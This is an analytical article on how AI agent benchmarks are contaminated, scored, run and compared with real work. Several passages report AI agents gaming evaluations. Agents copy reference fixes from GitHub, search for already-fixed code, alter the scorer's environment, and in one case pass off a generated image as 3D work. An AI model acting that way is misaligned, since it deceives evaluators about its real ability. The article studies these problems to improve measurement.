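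While Kimi K3.1 Pro worked on Terminal-Bench 4.0, its output included apparent rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks. For its predecessor, Kimi K3, this happened on one task. The agent has to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach for one of the benchmark's tasks, and the hidden tests check the range of each voice. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges, which aren't in the instructions.

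A model could know the usual ranges of choir voices from a music textbook, so this example isn't conclusive. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also cites a result that is harder to explain that way, from an earlier investigation by Schaeffer and Räuker. When they edited a task to contradict one of its hidden rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

### Finding the answer during the test

An agent with internet access can sometimes look up the developers' fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds. Copying had therefore raised its score by 114 tasks out of 731, or about 16 percentage points.

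The environment can also contain the answer. Both SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro accidentally included later versions of the code, in which the bugs were already fixed. Models differ in how often they look for these fixes, which can distort comparisons between them. Shi reports that Claude Opus 4.6 looked in 25% of attempts and GPT models in none, but does not report how often the searches succeeded.

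Benchmarks that test web research can't block the internet. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak: search results that identify the benchmark, pages that reveal the question's context, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. An agent that finds the third kind can simply copy the answer, while the other two can still narrow its search.

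### Scorers that the agent can influence

If the scorer runs on the same machine as the agent, the agent can make changes there that affect its score. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that a program built to exploit such weaknesses scored about 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks.

Interference seems to be much rarer when agents are trying to do the tasks. Dan and colleagues rescored each patch in a clean container and found only a handful of tasks where an agent had passed because of changes outside its patch. But even rare cases matter when the leading agents' scores differ by only a few tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models may have learned to exploit loopholes during training, so evaluators increasingly have to look for them.

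### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Protects against | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dated tasks | Memory | Constant collecting and checking | Newer models may have seen them |
| Private tasks | Memory and lookup | The owner has to run every test | Outsiders can't check for faults |
| Tasks written from scratch | Memory and lookup | Experts' time | Protection fades after publication |
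| Marker strings | Memory | Almost nothing | Developers have to filter for them |
| Separate scoring machine | Interference | Some extra computing | Misses tricks inside the patch |
| No internet access | Lookup | Excludes tasks that need the web | Has no effect on memory |
| Review of episode records | Lookup and interference | Time or a judging model | Finds problems only afterwards |

Scoring in a separate environment and blocking internet access take some engineering work at the start but little afterwards, so most new coding benchmarks should do both. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a numerical computing framework, applies each patch in a fresh container and runs the tests there. Its developers say that testing behaviour makes memorising one particular solution less useful, though it doesn't remove the risk.

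Protecting a benchmark against models that have memorized its answers takes more work because the protection has to be renewed. The exception is a marker string, or "canary", which takes little work. Designers put this unique piece of text in a benchmark's files so that developers can remove any document containing it from their training data. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for these strings and password protection for the files. Neither helps SWE-bench much, because the gold patches are also in the projects' own code, which has no marker.

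Developers can also check their training data directly for copies of benchmark items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for passages that are identical, nearly identical or similar in meaning. This can catch reworded copies that have lost their marker, but it covers only the new training tasks, not what the model had learned before.

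Private tasks give stronger protection, and SWE-bench Pro has two private sets for this reason. Evaluators who test a commercial model over the internet must still place some trust in its developer, because the tasks pass through the developer's servers. OpenAI used privately written tasks and trained graders for its benchmark GDPval, and describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

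In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues blocked all internet access except the connection to the model, scored patches in a clean container and reviewed the records. They also had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing the tasks, and repaired or removed 480 faulty ones. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, so it didn't need to look up the answers. It may have remembered some of them, because the fixes are older than the models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their defences don't prevent memorisation.

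Evaluators can also leave out the affected tasks. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged tasks from its main results. This takes little work, but the adjusted score is only as reliable as the screening.

### Training on the same kind of task

Developers can also use these environments to train models by reinforcement learning, because the scorer can easily supply a reward for every attempt. Such training has become a major part of model development. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) attributes recent gains by coding agents largely to reinforcement learning, and it released more than 120,000 repository tasks for training. Beam's developers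 used tasks from their own pipeline, paid suppliers and seven public collections, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Scorer errors do more damage in training than in testing. Wrongly accepting an answer adds one undeserved success to a test result, but in training it rewards the model for whatever fooled the scorer, and the model may learn to do it again. WebShop's trained agent learned to neglect product options because a quick, roughly suitable purchase earned partial credit. Beam's developers filtered out tasks with vague instructions and scored patches in a separate environment during training as well.

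In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) provide the best evidence that this training teaches more than a test's format. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks, none taken from the benchmarks used for testing. The reward was the share of requested checks that the model's work passed, so passing 3 of 12 earned 0.25. The reward dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before, even if it passed every requested check.

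| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Newer than the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | No |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Yes |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | Yes |

The model improved on all six benchmarks, including two that used scaffolds not used in training. The smallest gain was on SWE-bench Pro, which had the same task format as the training and a similar scaffold. If the model had learned only the format, SWE-bench Pro should have shown one of the largest gains.

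Some of these results rest on very few tasks. On SWE-Marathon, successes rose from one to five, and Mehta and colleagues ran the trained model only once on each benchmark. They also work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks and has an interest in showing that the tasks are effective. All six benchmarks are coding tests with hidden checks, so the model could still have learned habits that suit such tests.

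Two other results suggest that skills can transfer more widely. Mehta and colleagues cite their group's earlier work, in which training a model on office tasks with no software engineering raised its SWE-bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes an earlier method, SWE-RL, which trained a model on the history of software projects and also improved its results on reasoning tasks.

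Practice can raise a score far beyond a model's general ability, as it did for the small models trained on WebShop. The drops on MaxxBench may be a milder form of this effect. Training can produce real skill, but a high score on a familiar kind of test doesn't show how much of that skill carries over to unfamiliar work.

Unequal practice also makes rankings unreliable. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) argues that one model can beat another just because it has seen more of that type of task. It proposes giving every model the same practice before the test. This requires training the models, which outsiders usually can't do with commercial ones. They can still compare a model's results across benchmarks with different formats. A model that has practised for only one of them should do unusually well on that one.

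## Running the test and reporting the number

A model's score can vary widely with how researchers run the test, even on a benchmark it was never trained for. Researchers choose a scaffold and a budget, which limits the time, money or text the agent can use on each task. Removing a $2 limit, for example, more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4's score on SWE-bench Pro. A score therefore depends on the model, scaffold and budget together, although leaderboards often list it under the model's name alone.

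### The same model in different scaffolds

SWE-agent scored much higher on SWE-bench in 2024 than models that had to write a patch in one try, but other scaffolds soon scored higher with the same models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists GPT-4o at 23.2% with SWE-agent and 38.8% with a scaffold called Agentless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, and mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, reached 76.8%.

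Stronger models may depend less on their scaffolds, but these figures come from different research groups, which may have used different settings. CAIS made a more direct comparison by running three OpenAI models on SWE-bench Pro with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and with Terminus 2, which gives the model only a command line.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
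| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

With Terminus 2, the full model beats nano, the smallest, by 13 points. With Codex, that lead shrinks to less than three points, and nano overtakes mini. Someone deciding whether the full model is worth its higher price could reach opposite conclusions from the two columns.

A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best for its models. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 engineering tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent. Sol scored 73.6% with OpenAI's Codex, and Opus scored 69.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent made three attempts per task, so the gaps are about three and nine attempts out of 159, which could be due to chance.

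Using one scaffold for every model can also favor some models over others. On the web tasks in Online-Mind2Web, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found a similar pattern on 45 SWE-bench tasks, where Codex was the best scaffold for two models and OpenCode for two others. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), however, the Hermes Agent scaffold came first with all three models tested.

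### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold, or harness, often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other when they used the same scaffold. Changing only the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

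This comparison favours Zhang and colleagues' argument, because models chosen for being similar will have similar scores. Some of the figures also come from the leaderboards of companies that sell agent software. But they do say that an experiment would prove them wrong if it varied both models and scaffolds and found that the models made more difference.

Dan and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

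| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold explained another 0.4%. Differences between tasks explained 32%, and most of the rest was unexplained variation between attempts.

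This is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' claim, but it doesn't settle the question. Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two models and probably accounts for most of the models' share. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 score so high that a better scaffold could hardly help them. All three scaffolds are also competent, and a badly matched one can lower scores much more. Zhang and colleagues cite a test on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in which GPT-5 scored 46% with SWE-agent and 12% with a general-purpose scaffold. The choice among good scaffolds probably matters less for today's strongest models than it did for GPT-4o, at least on tasks they can nearly always solve.

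The scaffold can still affect the cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent.

Even a very strong model can depend heavily on its set-up when a task requires it to remember what it has learned. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the organisers' results, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

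ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses an earlier model to explain how the standard and adapted set-ups differ. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize reports both results because the standard score shows how models compare with the same minimal tools, while the adapted score shows what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it.

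### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models generate their output partly at random. Three measures account for this variation. *pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose two agents each have a pass@1 of 50% on a set of 100 tasks. One always solves the same 50 tasks and fails the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of solving each task.

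| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A programmer with good tests might prefer the erratic agent, since they can use the tests to find the attempt that worked. Pass@8 is almost irrelevant to an airline's customers, who usually get one attempt each. The airline would want a high pass^8, so that the agent handles the same request correctly for every customer.

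Researchers estimate both measures from repeated runs. If c of n runs on a task succeed, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*AgentWorld* (2026), which tests agents that search for information, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of those runs contains no failure, so pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The agent's pass@8 is 100%, because with only two failures, any eight runs must include a success.

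*AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Ten runs of one task are too few to show that. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. The formula gives the right answer on average, but for a single task its estimate jumps from 2.2% with eight successes in ten runs to 20% with nine and 100% with ten. It becomes useful when researchers average it over many tasks.

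tau-bench's designers introduced pass^k to test whether customer-service agents are consistent. In their 2024 tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. Its success rate fell to just under 25% when it had to complete the same task eight times out of eight. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, the figure would have been only about 2%. So GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks, but on many others its success depended on luck.

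Newer agents can also be inconsistent. *When Agents Fail* reports that the share of tasks solved at least once in four runs was 19.4 percentage points higher than the average success rate over those runs. A leaderboard that reported only the best of four attempts would make such an agent look much more dependable than it is.

In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis rather than web or coding work, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one group of tasks, and the best agent reached 11.1%. The same failures recurred across attempts, so more attempts would not have helped much. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, meaning that it solved a task on all three attempts whenever it solved it at least once.

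It helps to report how many tasks an agent solved always, sometimes and never across repeated runs, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar steps and costs a similar amount each time. An agent that always succeeds but occasionally costs ten times as much as usual would be hard to budget for.

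### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its designers could have chosen, and a different selection would give a different score. For a success rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points. A score of 70% on DeepSWE's 113 tasks has a margin of about ±8 points, so the agent's success rate on a much larger set of similar tasks could plausibly be between 62% and 78%.

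Epoch AI notes that each set-up on the DeepSWE leaderboard is run on every task four times. This makes 452 attempts. Putting 452 into the formula gives a margin of about ±4, which is too small because the attempts still cover only 113 tasks. Repeating the tasks reduces the effect of luck within each task, but not the effect of which tasks the designers chose.

Suppose half the variation in an agent's results comes from differences between tasks and half from luck within each task. At an average score of 70%, the margins would be as follows.

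| Runs of each task | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.4 points |
| 4 | ±6.7 points |
| Unlimited | ±6.0 points |

A run-to-run confidence interval like the one in DeepSWE's data covers only the uncertainty that more runs can reduce. It shows how much the score might change if someone ran the same tasks again, which is enough to detect whether an update broke an agent. The interval is too narrow for a claim about general coding ability because it leaves out how much the score might change on different tasks.

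Even the full margin leaves out some sources of error. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but more than a third of the original SWE-bench tasks come from Django, and an agent that understands Django well will tend to do well on all of them. Faulty scorers also add errors that don't shrink with more tasks.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more precise than comparing their totals. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K3 scored 96.0% with Pi and 97.7% with OpenCode, and the margins around these scores overlap. But the two set-ups had different results on only 23 tasks, of which OpenCode solved 17 and Pi solved six. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. Dan and colleagues made nine such comparisons, so this result could still be due to chance. Leaderboards need to publish the result of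 every task for readers to make this kind of comparison.

### Cheap scoring and expensive tests

Scoring with a program is still cheap, as Kim's audit of DeepSWE showed. Most of the money now goes on running the agent.

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues paid an average of $2.30 per task for GPT-6 Astra, $2.90 for models in Claude Code and $3 for Gemini. One run of all 642 tasks therefore costs roughly $1,500 to $1,900, and the eight runs needed to measure pass^8 would cost $12,000 to $15,000. Each task has a 50-minute limit, so running them one at a time would take up to 22 days.

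*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used hundreds of virtual machines to cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Its 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The cost of a run varied widely by benchmark, averaging $13 for ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, and over $450 for Online-Mind2Web. The team didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because it expected the run to cost about $20,000. Scoring that benchmark is also expensive because it needs an LLM judge.

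*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800. GAIA alone can cost up to $2,829 with the most expensive models. A university group could afford the median cost, but probably not several attempts with every leading model.

Spending more on a test doesn't reliably raise the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. A weaker set-up can even cost more to test, because it runs longer before failing. With ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at its highest reasoning setting, and 35.2% for about $50,000 with reasoning turned off. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in coding, where a typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as a typical successful one.

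Automatic scoring makes the whole test cheap only when episodes are short or the model is inexpensive. It also saves money when researchers fix a scorer and re-score saved results. For long tasks, cutting the number of tasks or attempts saves more money than simplifying the scorer, but fewer tasks mean a wider margin of error.

### What to publish with a score

A reader needs eight pieces of information to interpret a score. Dan and colleagues report nearly all of them for their run of Kimi K3 with Pi. The margin of error in the table comes from the formula above.

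| Item | Kimi K3 on SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|
| Model version | Kimi K3, maximum reasoning effort |
| Scaffold | Pi, version 0.85.0 |
| Budget | 50 minutes per task, no limit on turns |
| Attempts | One per task, with one rerun after an unsuccessful timeout or crash of the test system |
| Excluded tasks | None of the 642; five scorer crashes counted as failures |
| Uncertainty | 96.0%, ±1.5 points |
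| Cost | 1.3 million tokens per solved task |
| Episode records | All published |

The rerun rule gives the agent a second chance at some tasks it would otherwise have failed. Rules for errors can also affect the score. On DeepSWE, running out of time counts as a failure, but an attempt that fails because the model provider's service broke down doesn't count.

A model's name may not be enough to identify it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice, and that services which resell access may supply compressed versions. A report should therefore include the provider and the date of the test. It should also give the scaffold's version, because scaffolds change too. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and models' scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's main graph now leaves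 out the older results.

Excluding tasks can inflate a score. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If a model solves 75% of those 477 but would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 71.6%. The effect is often much smaller. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, and estimates that leaving them out would change GPT-5 mini's score on another leaderboard by only 0.1 points. Readers can check the effect only if the report lists the excluded tasks.

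Publishing at least a sample of the episode records lets outsiders look for problems that don't show up in the score. When the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team reviewed its records, it found that a scaffold supplied with tau-bench included benchmark tasks among its worked examples, so it had to discard runs it had already paid for. It also found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. Most web benchmarks give such an agent the same zero as one that gives up without booking anything, although using the wrong card could cost a customer hundreds of dollars.

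## Comparing scores with real work

Even a carefully measured score doesn't establish how useful an agent will be at real work. WebShop tested this by running its agents on Amazon and eBay. The closest equivalent for code is to show an agent's fixes to the people who would have to maintain them.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four active project maintainers review 296 pull requests that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These are three of the benchmark's 12 projects and supply 95 of its 500 tasks. The published counts imply that 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

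The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood before each repair. They either accepted a pull request or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. METR made things slightly easier for the agents by deleting leftover debugging files from their patches and telling the maintainers not to expect new tests, which a project would normally want.

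Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the gold patches, which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% got an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points lower, or 24.2 points lower after adjusting for inconsistent reviewers. Even with that adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

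The gap is reported to a decimal place, but its size is less certain than that. A rate of 68% on 47 patches has a margin of error of about ±13 points, which METR left out of its calculation. Across that range, the adjusted gap would run from about 18 to 30 points. Some maintainers may also have recognised a repair their project had already merged, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large.

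METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests, although OpenAI has found serious faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's tasks. To check this assumption, the maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, and found a valid repair for only one task. Correcting for this hardly changed the result. Even if the maintainers had accepted one in six of all the failed patches, the gap would still be about 14 points.

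### Working code that nobody wants

The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Patches rejected for the first two reasons are ordinary false accepts, like those researchers have found by adding tests. With the third, the scorer worked as designed, but the maintainers wanted more than working code.

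The reasons changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 produced working repairs for many tasks that had been outright failures, but the repairs were badly written, so its acceptance rate barely rose. Most of the progress from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, and the number of tasks passed rose only from 60 to 63 out of 95. GPT-5 passed 61, but its code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

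Each agent in METR's study had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The study therefore measures how often an agent's first draft is good enough, which matters to a maintainer with many drafts to review. An agent that can respond to comments would probably do better. METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

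### Putting the maintainers' standards into a scorer

FrontierCode is designed to score what METR's maintainers judged by hand. Cognition, which makes it, sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people compare such agents. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each.

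That adds up to at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. If a maintainer's time is worth $100 an hour, each task cost $4,000 to write, whereas SWE-bench got its tests for free.

Each task has a list of criteria, which the scorer checks in several ways. Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed any one of them. Such a patch scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including non-blocking ones such as readability.

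| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests, sometimes adapted to the agent's solution |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the original, faulty code |
| Scope | Limits on which files and how many lines the patch changes |
| Project rules | The project's build and style checks must succeed |
| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with written criteria |

The adapted tests are meant to avoid a common fault in SWE-bench Pro, where tests require the developers' function names. A tool called mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or the code around them, until the names match. The tests then run as usual. This should prevent many correct solutions from being rejected, but the result then depends partly on a model, and a careless edit could hide a real bug.

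Running the agent's own tests on the faulty code shows whether they fail, as they must to detect the bug. A test that always fails would also get through this check, so the tests need to be run on the repaired code as well.

One task, from the C++ project jsonschema, is to send every warning through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

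An ordinary unit test would probably have missed this fault. A score of zero still seems harsh, because a real reviewer could leave a one-line comment and the agent could fix it in seconds. FrontierCode, like METR's study, doesn't give the agent a chance to revise its work after review.

Before a task is accepted, its author must try to fool the scorer with a lazy solution, then write a valid solution that differs from the reference and check that it passes. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether their scores spread out properly. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer false accepts and in another as fewer false accepts and false rejects. Outsiders can't easily check this figure because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. In its benchmark review *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch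 AI gives the verdict "Not enough info".

In June 2026, the best model on FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These sets overlap, and the figures imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50. The same model could therefore have looked nearly useless or fairly good in a headline, depending on which set was used.

### FrontierCode 2.0

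Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines. Cognition tested eight models on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
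| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Opus 5.5 scored nine points lower on version 2.0 and Kimi K3 more than 26 points lower, though neither model had changed. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 11 points to 28, so version 2.0 separates them much better.

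In November, Anthropic reported that its new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% and the older Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%. Small gaps between different companies' models should be read with some caution because, according to Epoch AI, FrontierCode runs different models in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

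Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions report a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, the agent is supposed to find and fix both. OpenAI criticised a similar requirement in the SymPy task from SWE-bench Verified. Cognition argues that a thorough agent could infer the extra work from the instructions and the existing code. That is a reasonable standard for a duplicated bug, and people expect the same of experienced colleagues. But it depends on the maintainer correctly judging what an outsider could infer, which may be hard for the people who know a project best.

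### Asking whether a client would pay

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses human judges for every result. Its 240 projects are mostly work that freelancers had already done for paying clients, such as 3D product models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data visualisations. A typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few had taken more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

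The agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed list of criteria for each project, but work could meet every item and still look unprofessional, especially design work. The early agents also failed in simpler ways. About 36% of their submissions were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, and about 18% had corrupt, empty or unusable files.

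The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems, because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each approved 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. When evaluators compared two agents' work, they gave the same answer 57% of the time, against 33% by chance, and opposite answers only 6% of the time. So they were not guessing, but they found close cases hard to judge, and those cases matter much more now that the best agent passes two in five projects.

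| Date | Best automation rate | Agent or model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| February 2026 | 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The best result rose from six projects to 99 in 13 months. The later figure comes from Anthropic's own table, which lists 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

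Better set-ups account for some of the rise. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 had already received more time and software than the first agents and scored only about 4%, so most of the later improvement probably came from the models.

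The projects are real, but Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. They also left out back-end development, the code that runs on a company's servers, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser. Brand and Burnham point out that this tilts the index towards multimedia. It therefore overlaps little with SWE-bench, so an agent could be excellent at one and poor at the other.

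The index's results also suggest that how long a task takes people may be a poor measure of how hard it is for agents. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They could finish some digital art and coding work in minutes, but couldn't reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

### Tests, rubrics and people

| | Unit tests | Rubric applied by a model | Human judgment |
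|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a task | Almost nothing if the tests already exist | Over 40 hours on FrontierCode, including its tests | $41 on average for a freelancer's old project, plus checking |
| Cost of scoring one attempt | Less than one cent on DeepSWE | Calls to a language model | About 34 minutes of work on the Remote Labor Index |
| Repeatability | Usually the same verdict every time | Can vary from run to run | Reviewers differ on close cases |
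| What it tends to miss | Poor code and untested behaviour | Faults that nobody listed | Faults that a quick inspection doesn't reveal |

Rubrics work best when each item checks for a fact. Brand and Burnham consider it reasonable to have a model grade answers in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of office work in law, banking and consulting, because most of its criteria are statements that an answer either contains or doesn't. A model's grades are less convincing for design, or for anything the judge has to open in specialist software.

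The Center for AI Safety built an LLM judge for the Remote Labor Index that opened each submission and decided whether a client would accept it. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

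For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. Catching this requires opening the 3D file and looking at the shapes. Agents are still bad at this kind of computer work, and so was the judge that evaluated them.

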